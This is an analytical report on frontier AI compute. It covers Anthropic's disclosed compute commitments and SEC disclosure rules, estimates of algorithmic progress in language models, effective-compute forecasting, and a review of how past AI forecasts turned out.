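Reuters's $518 billion is the sum of six amounts: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD. The first four make up 80% of the total, the same share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. "At least" is an odd description of the total because the xAI amount is a maximum, and Anthropic could cancel most of that contract with 90 days' notice.

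Tom's Hardware's lowest total is $264 billion higher than Reuters'. About $53 billion of the difference comes from larger amounts for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The other $211 billion comes from deals Reuters didn't include, with the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda and for TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. MarketWatch's $807 billion equals the top of Tom's Hardware's range, so the two outlets probably added up much the same contracts and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

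Fortune's figure is harder to reconcile with other reports. UA.News dates the $417 billion of agreements to the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at that date. The smaller figure excludes equipment leases, but the Broadcom leases are far too small to explain the gap.

Anthropic's own total is the highest, even though it excludes arrangements without a fixed sum. The AMD deal has no fixed sum, so Anthropic presumably left out about $20 billion that both Reuters and Tom's Hardware had counted. The seven largest contracts that IBTimes UK lists from the final prospectus come to about $646 billion, taking the minimum for Microsoft and the maximum for SpaceX. At least $255 billion, more than a quarter of the total, must therefore come from smaller or less visible deals that a tally of the best-known contracts would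 miss.

The $900.9 billion is due over many years, so it doesn't measure present spending either. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion of it in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. The first-year amount is still about three times Anthropic's annualised spending on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the suppliers must deliver the capacity before Anthropic pays for it, so delays in building data centres would also delay the payments.

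The prospectus revealed more about these commitments than about revenue, because leaks had already made revenue fairly well known. According to Augment Pulse, a newsletter that tried to reconstruct the accounts before publication, Anthropic had projected revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter, and the actual figure was $11.6 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which used only public documents, found just over $180 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's announcements, a fifth of the total that the company later published.

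### What the law compels and what it permits

The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register shares with the SEC before it offers them to the American public. Under SEC rules, the prospectus must include audited annual accounts, the main risks, and management's discussion of the results and of how the company will meet its need for cash. That discussion must cover material cash requirements under known contracts, including the type of obligation and the period in which payment is due. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors can sue if the company misstates or omits a material fact.

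These rules don't specifically require companies to report FLOP, numbers of chips or the cost of a training run, so a company has to disclose such a figure only if investors would need it to judge the business. This is why Anthropic's prospectus gives the compute bill to within a few million dollars but doesn't estimate the computation that went into any model. Listed cloud companies' capital expenditure is public because it is a standard line in the cash-flow statement.

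A company can delay disclosure by submitting drafts of its registration statement to the SEC confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one, but gave no financial figures. The company must publish the registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it presents the offering to investors. Anthropic published its price range exactly 15 days after its public filing. Confidential review had kept its accounts private for nearly five months, apart from what leaked.

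Companies also have a separate, narrower right to redact. A company must attach certain important contracts to its filing, but it may black out terms that are not material and are of a kind it treats as private or confidential. Since 2019 it has not needed the SEC's permission in advance, though the SEC can ask for the full text and object. A developer might use this right to hide the hourly price of a chip or the delivery date for one building. The right covers the attached contracts, not the prospectus itself, so a company can't use it to remove a material total from its accounts. A company worth about $1 trillion would find it hard to argue that $900.9 billion in obligations was unimportant to investors.

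### When a supplier's filing exposes its customer

A developer that never sells shares to the public can still appear in the filings of a supplier that does. SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May 2026, before its share sale in June. The passage that Willison (2026) quoted that day named Anthropic and gave the $1.25 billion a month and the end date of May 2029. The amendment of 3 June added the 325,000 GPUs. Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft on 1 June and published its own prospectus almost five months later.

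A reader who knew the number of GPUs could calculate much more than the price, including how much computation the chips could perform. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, 325,000 chips perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. A rival could also learn when the contract ended and that either side could leave after the first three months with 90 days' notice. A confidentiality agreement between a supplier and its customer doesn't release the supplier from its duty to disclose material information to its own investors.

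SpaceX may have disclosed more than it had to. It presented the contract as an example of how it could earn money from its computing capacity, and a well-known customer strengthened that case. Its first results as a listed company were less specific. They showed that its AI division earned $2.6 billion in a quarter, but The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* notes that SpaceX identified one buyer of compute only by a label. American accounting rules require a company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer. By then SpaceX had signed compute contracts with both Anthropic and Google, so readers could not be sure from the label who the buyer was.

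A supplier's filing also goes out of date. The payments in the June filing, $1.25 billion a month, come to $45 billion over three years. By October, Anthropic had signed further agreements that could bring its total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. An outsider relying on the June filing would have identified the right supplier but counted less than half of the possible total.

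OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share sale, but Tom's Hardware reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing this year, so it has not had to publish a prospectus. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, the accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute.

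That would be about twice what Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in the same year. The comparison is rough because some of the money was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for compute. The leak covered a single year, and nobody has to update it. Anthropic has to keep reporting its results now that its shares trade publicly. To learn what OpenAI spent in 2026, outsiders must wait for its prospectus, another leak or a supplier's filing.

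## How algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by picking a fixed level of performance and tracking how much training compute it takes to reach it. If one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and another reached the same score two years later with 10²³, methods became ten times as efficient in two years, or about 3.2x a year. Cheaper chips don't affect the result, because compute is counted in operations rather than dollars. A developer's accounts aren't enough to measure this progress, because they show what it paid for compute but not how much performance it got from each FLOP.

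### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's level

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to image recognition. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses. They retrained AlexNet, which got 79.1% right. They then trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet, using the same counting method as OpenAI in 2018.

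OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that by 2019 a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet itself had needed in 2012. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Moore's law would have cut the cost of compute 11-fold over the same period. Some of the efficiency gain came from making fewer passes through the data and some from using fewer operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass but needed only an eleventh as many passes, making it 4.3 times as efficient. EfficientNet used half as many operations per pass as AlexNet and cut the number of passes 22-fold.

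The 44x estimate is quite sensitive to the accuracy target. AlexNet trained for 90 passes through the training data but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a gain of about 30x, so lowering the target by 0.3 percentage points reduces the estimate by almost a third.

Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought that 44x was probably an underestimate, mainly because the measurement starts only once somebody has reached the capability. Earlier methods might have needed vastly more compute to match AlexNet, and the 44x excludes that advance. They argued that such advances might amount to a factor of 100 or more. They also noted that designers had tuned the later networks for final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and that the AlexNet they retrained probably started from better initial values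 than the original. Counting FLOP also misses the gains from less precise arithmetic and from using chips more fully.

Other tasks showed faster progress over shorter periods. In translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years. But Hernandez and Brown had only a few such comparisons, and they didn't know how well any of them represented AI as a whole.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* raises the more basic problem that estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the test and the score chosen. Better methods seem to matter little when the score is easy enough for old methods to reach with a bit more compute, but they seem to explain nearly all of the improvement when the score is so hard that old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

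### Estimating progress from many models at once

Researchers can't retrain frontier language models in this way, because each run costs too much and the developers don't publish the code or the data. Later researchers have instead collected results for many existing models and used statistics to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model performs from its size and its training data:

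L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants to estimate from data. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, and modelled algorithmic progress as the fixed percentage by which these grow every year even if the real numbers stay the same.

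Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is parameters and D is data, so gains in effective parameters and effective data multiply. Suppose better methods double effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12. Over two years, effective parameters double and effective data quadruples, so effective compute grows eightfold, doubling every eight months.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, which people usually quote as 3x. The paper used about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, scored on Wikipedia articles and on an older text collection called Penn Treebank. It compared around 90 versions of an equation for predicting loss, based on how well each worked on models it hadn't been fitted to.

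The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Researchers with better methods may also have more compute, in which case the effect of one can be wrongly attributed to the other. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey by Anson Ho himself, reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". With newer data, the interval around 3x runs from 1.5x to 64x.

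Another difficulty is that few tests can compare models released several years apart, because strong recent models get nearly everything right on old tests and old models get nearly everything wrong on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links different tests through the models scored on several of them. (Google DeepMind paid for the study and employs two of its five authors.) Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each test gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The study fits all these numbers to bring the predictions as close as possible to 1,324 real scores, from 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

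They then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a given increase in compute adds, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, they needed models that used the same method but different amounts of compute. They found enough data for only three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so they estimate algorithmic progress at 6x a year.

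The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 models gives progress of 4x a year (interval 1x to 10x), while estimating it from the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x (7x to 50x). Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so the formula attributes more of the overall improvement to methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The full range of 1x to 50x therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

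### Catching up with the frontier

Matching last year's best model is easier than building it was. A company catching up knows that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. The compute needed to repeat an achievement can therefore fall much faster than methods improve at the frontier.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this catch-up rate at 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The author, Aaron Scher, took a dozen score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each threshold, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to their compute over time.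 The median slope was 16x a year. An average giving more weight to the thresholds he trusted more was 57x, which he rounded to 60x.

The individual slopes ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year, each based on two to eight models. The 30,000x comes from a threshold that xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with, on Epoch's estimates, much less compute. Grok 3 had used more compute than it needed to get there, and as Scher acknowledges, the field didn't discover a tenfold improvement in that week. When he left out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another very large model, the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x, so the median looks like the better summary.

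As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given performance falls by around 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to use, which this measure excludes.

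Scher's best guess for catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 in September 2025 after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, so he forecast that some model would reach 65 within a year with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A commenter who had called the method unreliable forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a nearly thirteenfold reduction, which is still much faster than 3x a year.

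### Better data, borrowed models and larger runs

In most of these estimates, "algorithmic progress" means whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the name is misleading, because much of that improvement comes from better training data. A comparison by Epoch AI supports him. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10x a year would make its methods about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. The data changed enormously, from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about.

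Multiplying separately measured improvements can overstate their combined effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public data collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two would suggest a 44-fold gain, but the newest recipe with the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57x a year.

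Their models used about a fifty-millionth of the compute that Epoch estimates for Grok 4, and the balance may well differ at that scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think that better recipes mainly helped by making very large runs possible, because they kept training stable across more parameters and more chips. Experiments on small models would not show that effect.

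Their test also consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, came out worse than the much smaller web collection that preceded it. The result might well have been different on a test of programming or biology. Scher's index has a related bias because it includes many recent tests of tasks that nobody trained models for two years earlier, which makes the old models look weak and progress since then look fast. Developers may also train specifically for well-known tests, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

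Distillation can produce very large apparent gains when the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, an apparent gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled because they want to measure methods at the frontier. Scher keeps them because a company that is catching up can learn from an existing model. Each choice suits its purpose, but developers often don't reveal whether they distilled a model, so both datasets probably include distilled models that aren't identified as such.

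The remaining reason for disagreement is that some improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the innovations they tested made a model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying their separate effects predicted 21.7 times.

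That is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Much of the gap closes if the advantage of one innovation, the transformer, grows with scale. The transformer is the design behind almost all current language models, and it replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that needed more compute. Extending that trend to a typical large training run of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Researchers had also been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and correcting this gave a further 3.7-fold gain. All other improvements combined gave a gain of about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year, and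 the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

On this account, much of the measured progress came from using the same few ideas in ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP gained about 20x from better methods over roughly a decade, less than the 32x that Moore's law would have given them. They also show that the measured rate depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as runs get larger, but they show no progress relative to ordinary transformers because they are twice as efficient at every size.

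These results are extrapolated a very long way, and Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the paper projected its findings across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out improvements in data, and a small change in the assumed trend for LSTMs would change the total considerably. Still, the central finding agrees with developers' reports that an idea's value in small experiments is often a poor guide to its value in a large run.

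### Calculating effective compute

The estimates that refer to language models are easier to compare side by side:

| Source | Rate a year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x, one standard deviation | small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | sensitive to the extrapolation | 2012–2023, relative to LSTMs |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3x | 1.5x to 64x on newer data | pre-training, 2012–2023 |
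| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6x | 1x to 50x | models at the frontier of capability |
| Epoch AI's survey | 10x | 2x to 50x | all training, as a judgement |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x around a best guess of 20x | catching up, 2023–2025 |

Patel and Han's range is narrow because it covers only the noise in their experiment, and not the effect of their choice of recipes, data and test, which probably matters more. Ho's 10x in the Epoch AI survey is his best guess after reading the other estimates, and he jokes about how imprecise it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written for governments, gives 2x to 6x and cites a single study from 2024. Officials who use that range leave out most of the upper end of the newer estimates.

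Effective compute multiplies these rates by the growth in physical compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that it grew 7.5 million-fold from 2012 to 2018, because the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image recognition methods became 25 times as efficient. A developer using 2012 methods would therefore have needed 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 run to match the best systems of 2018. Hernandez and Brown considered this estimate more speculative than their other results, because it applies a rate from image recognition to systems that translated text or played games.

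The same calculation today starts with training compute growing about 5x a year, or 125-fold over three years. If algorithmic progress is 2x a year, effective compute grows 10x a year, or 1,000-fold over three years. If progress is 10x a year, the three-year growth is 125,000-fold, and at 50x, the top of Ho's range, it is almost 16 million-fold. The rate of algorithmic progress is far more uncertain than the growth in training compute, and any single figure for effective compute assumes one of these rates.

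The right rate also depends on the question. Scher's 60x describes how quickly a follower can reproduce an existing capability, so multiplying it by the growth of the largest runs would greatly exaggerate progress at the frontier. It is more useful for judging how soon a given capability will fall below a legal compute threshold. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency gains partly depend on compute growth. A forecaster who assumes that training compute stops growing but keeps the efficiency rate at 3x would then overestimate progress, because part of that 3x came from the growth in compute.

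### A better method or a bigger run

All of the statistical methods require data on each model's training compute. Suppose a developer trained model A with 10²⁵ FLOP and published the figure. A year later it releases model B without disclosing the compute. Model B scores 0.5 units higher on the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which is about a year's progress at the frontier. With k at 0.168, that improvement corresponds to e^(0.5/0.168), or about 20, times as much effective compute.

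An outsider can see the 20x gain but not how much of it came from more compute and how much from better methods. If the developer used 20 times as much compute for B, its methods didn't improve at all, whereas if it used the same amount, they became 20 times as efficient. Tests of B would give the same results in either case.

An outside estimate of the compute can be too uncertain to show how much methods improved. Suppose Epoch put model B at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the same factor-of-five margin that Sevilla gave for Gemini Ultra. The central estimate would imply that methods improved 4x, the low end (10²⁵) that they improved 20x, and the high end (2.5 × 10²⁶) that they got slightly worse. That range covers almost every opinion about algorithmic progress, and any doubt about k or the test scores would widen it.

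Epoch AI gives a real example of the same problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with an estimated one-fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. But OpenAI may have had much better methods than xAI for some time, or xAI may have used compute inefficiently. One of the compute estimates may also be wrong, and an error of a factor of five would remove the difference.

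Non-disclosure also skews the sample of models researchers can study. One of the trend lines in Scher's data starts with Grok 3. OpenAI's o1 probably reached the same capability level first, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had to leave it out because he had no good estimate of its compute. With o1 included, the line would have started lower and fallen more slowly. The problem is worse for post-training, the stage that includes most reinforcement learning and accounts for a large part of recent progress. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, but finds too little public data to calculate a trend.

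Researchers can use public prices to estimate efficiency gains without knowing any model's training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, *Price of Progress*, which tracked what customers pay for a given level of performance. After limiting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated efficiency gains of about 3x a year. But this method measures the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training it.

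Outsiders can track compute and investment through sources such as customs records, satellite images and prospectuses. Better training methods leave no such evidence, so outsiders can only infer algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute from the overall improvement in models, and any error in the compute estimate carries over. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore lose the most accuracy when developers stop publishing. Developers can do the subtraction exactly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that progress was around 4x a year, and he could draw on internal figures that Epoch has to estimate.

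A developer could repair much of the damage by publishing each model's total training compute, without describing its methods. Competitors would also learn something from that figure that they can't currently know. If OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5 had needed only a fifth of Grok 4's compute, xAI would learn that a method five times as efficient existed, though not what it was.

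## What researchers gain from published figures

A confirmed training figure for GPT-5 would be useful to others besides xAI. Epoch researchers made the general case for publishing compute in *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion piece that appeared in *Communications of the ACM* soon after GPT-4 came out. They had looked at the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three AI conferences in 2021 and found that none stated its compute unambiguously. They asked researchers to report the FLOP used in the final training run, and did not accept chip type and training time as a substitute. According to Epoch AI's summary of the piece, reporting compute helps people work out whether improvements come from scale or from new methods and forecast what AI will be able to do, and it gives regulators something tangible to act on.

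### Scale or method

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effects of scale and method in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's compute, c, from its parameters and tokens, and related it to the model's score, y, on a broad test called MMLU-Pro:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀ c + period + developer + model

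The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The period term captures methods shared across the field, the developer term captures a company's private know-how, and the model term captures whatever remains. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Over roughly a year and a half, better shared methods raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have.

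Scale accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the best models, but methods mattered far more at lower levels of performance. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, and private and shared methods contributed about equally to that reduction.

Mertens and colleagues needed parameter and token counts to separate these effects, and they had to collect the token counts by hand. Many entries on the leaderboard they used were modified versions of the same models, so figures for 211 base models covered 770 entries. For 16 other models, including large proprietary ones, they used a website's estimates, the only source they could find.

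Those estimates matter because GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, is among the models whose developers disclose almost nothing. The study estimates its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch's figure for Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch knows of. By that estimate, the top model's compute grew 5,000-fold, and scale alone accounts for a rise of 2.9 in log-odds, more than the observed rise of 2.5. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the growth was at most about 630-fold, and scale would account for about 2.2. An overestimate would also help to explain why the study finds GPT-4.5 inefficient for an OpenAI model. Scale is still the largest factor with the lower figure, and it remained so when the researchers dropped all the models with estimated compute. But scale's share would be much clearer if OpenAI published GPT-4.5's training compute.

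The study also left out ten reasoning models because the researchers had no data on how much compute such models use while answering. Its results may not hold for them.

### Computing power for universities

Compute figures also show who can do this kind of research. Hernandez found it hard to say what his measurements implied about when very powerful AI would arrive, but he firmly concluded that academics were losing the ability to check industrial results as companies' training runs grew, and that the two groups were coming to study different things. He compared large computers to particle accelerators, which he wouldn't want only private companies to own, and told Koehler and colleagues that governments should consider giving academics large amounts of compute.

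Stanford HAI (2024) made a similar case with other figures. Many foundation models from industry were more than 50 times larger than those from universities. In 2011, new AI PhDs were equally likely to choose a university or a company, but in 2020 nearly 70% went into the private sector.

OpenAI has also made the particle-accelerator comparison, telling the US government that a shortage of compute would hold back universities, national laboratories and startups. OpenAI has an interest in this, since the research it describes would use frontier models like its own. Access to those models would also not address Hernandez's concern, because academics can't repeat the training if a company gives them only the finished model.

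Measuring the gap doesn't settle how much of it the public should pay to close, because universities could measure algorithmic progress much better than they do now without matching the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, repeating Grok 4's training run would cost about $700 million. A run with a hundredth of the compute would cost about $7 million, which a public research funder could plausibly afford. That run would be about 500,000 times larger than the ones in which Patel and Han compared old and new training recipes.

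### Forecasting from inputs

An input-based forecast compares the effective compute that developers will have in each year with the amount that some capability requires. Epoch AI published a fully documented example in 2023, the Direct Approach model, which forecasts transformative AI. The model treats it as achievable in the first year when

A × I × F > T

I is the number of dollars spent on the largest training run, F is the FLOP per dollar, A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year, and T is the effective compute required.

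Spending starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows quickly until it nears a cap, set as a share of the world economy. A dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at the start, so the largest run of 2023 comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency improves about 2.5x a year and eventually levels off. That rate is based on image recognition, and Epoch adjusted it for other kinds of model.

T is much harder to estimate. Epoch assumed that AI would be transformative once it could write scientific work that expert judges couldn't tell from a human's. The lower a model's loss, the more text a judge has to read before noticing a difference, so Epoch used a scaling law to work backwards from the length of a scientific paper, roughly 5,600 tokens, to the training run needed. It also had to guess how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. Its central guess, informed by a poll of its own staff, was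 53 times as much. Epoch called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

The model draws each quantity at random from a range, repeats the calculation many times and counts how often the requirement is met by a given year. The default settings gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median year of 2029. Epoch warned that these weren't its authors' considered views. The $61 million starting point was itself uncertain, because it was based on a tentative guess at GPT-4's cost.

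A simpler case shows how much each input matters. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and physical compute grows 5x a year. If methods become *a* times as efficient each year, developers reach the target in ln 1,000 ÷ ln(5*a*) years:

| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Time to reach 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5x | 4.3 years |
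| 3x | 15x | 2.6 years |
| 6x | 30x | 2.0 years |
| 50x | 250x | 1.3 years |

The range for algorithmic progress, 1x to 50x, moves the forecast date by three years. Epoch's interval for growth in training compute, 4x to 6x, moves it by only about five months if algorithmic progress is 3x. If the target is wrong and the capability needs 10,000 times the compute, the forecast with 3x algorithmic progress slips from 2.6 years to 3.4.

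*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a November paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, has no fixed compute requirement. It treats compute as something that speeds up research. Capability, F, runs from 0, a stage called the Automated Coder, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It rises at a rate of

dF/dt = θe^(ρF) × x^ε

The variable x is the compute used for capability research, and θ sets the overall pace. When ε is ½, quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The term e^(ρF) represents AI's help with its own development. For the same compute, this help makes research ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The paper assumes that total compute doubles every six months. Capability then takes about 15 months to get halfway and only about three more to get the rest of the way.

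Solving the same equation with other growth rates shows how much the result depends on the compute figure. Doubling every six months is 4x a year, but the peak speed of the world's installed AI chips grew only 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. At 2.6x, the result rises from 18 months to about 20, and with no growth in compute it rises to about 32. Keeping the growth in compute but removing AI's help with research gives 30 months, so the two assumptions matter about equally, but the growth of compute is much easier to check.

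### How well the forecasts have done

Trends in compute have been fairly predictable. In a story written in about 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that the best model of 2024 would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Filan noticed that this was exactly Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

Predictions of when a capability will arrive have been less accurate. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require, and when developers would have that much. AGI here means AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on her forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander judges its premises impressively correct but its date about twenty years too late. He compares her date with newer expectations rather than with an agreed arrival of AGI, so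 his verdict on the date is partly a forecast too.

Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was close on spending and FLOP per dollar, which had a good public record, but two criticisms of it concern quantities that nobody could look up. The first is algorithmic progress, which Alexander blames for the forecast's error in a passage quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra assumed that methods improved by 30% a year, and he puts the true rate at 200%. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of 14-fold and 59,000-fold. Her estimate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's work on AlexNet, though it was lower even than their 1.7x a year. The second is the compute that AGI requires. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander, objects that this is the hard part of such a forecast and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

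People have predicted test scores a year ahead with more success. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and inclined to expect rapid progress:

| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
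| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters' largest error was on revenue, partly because the survey gave them old data. Its starting figure was $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024, and by the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. The more optimistic forecasters might have tripled that to get $19.2 billion, so a current figure would have removed only about a fifth of the error. One participant, who wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

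Established experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, there were only 15 of these problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

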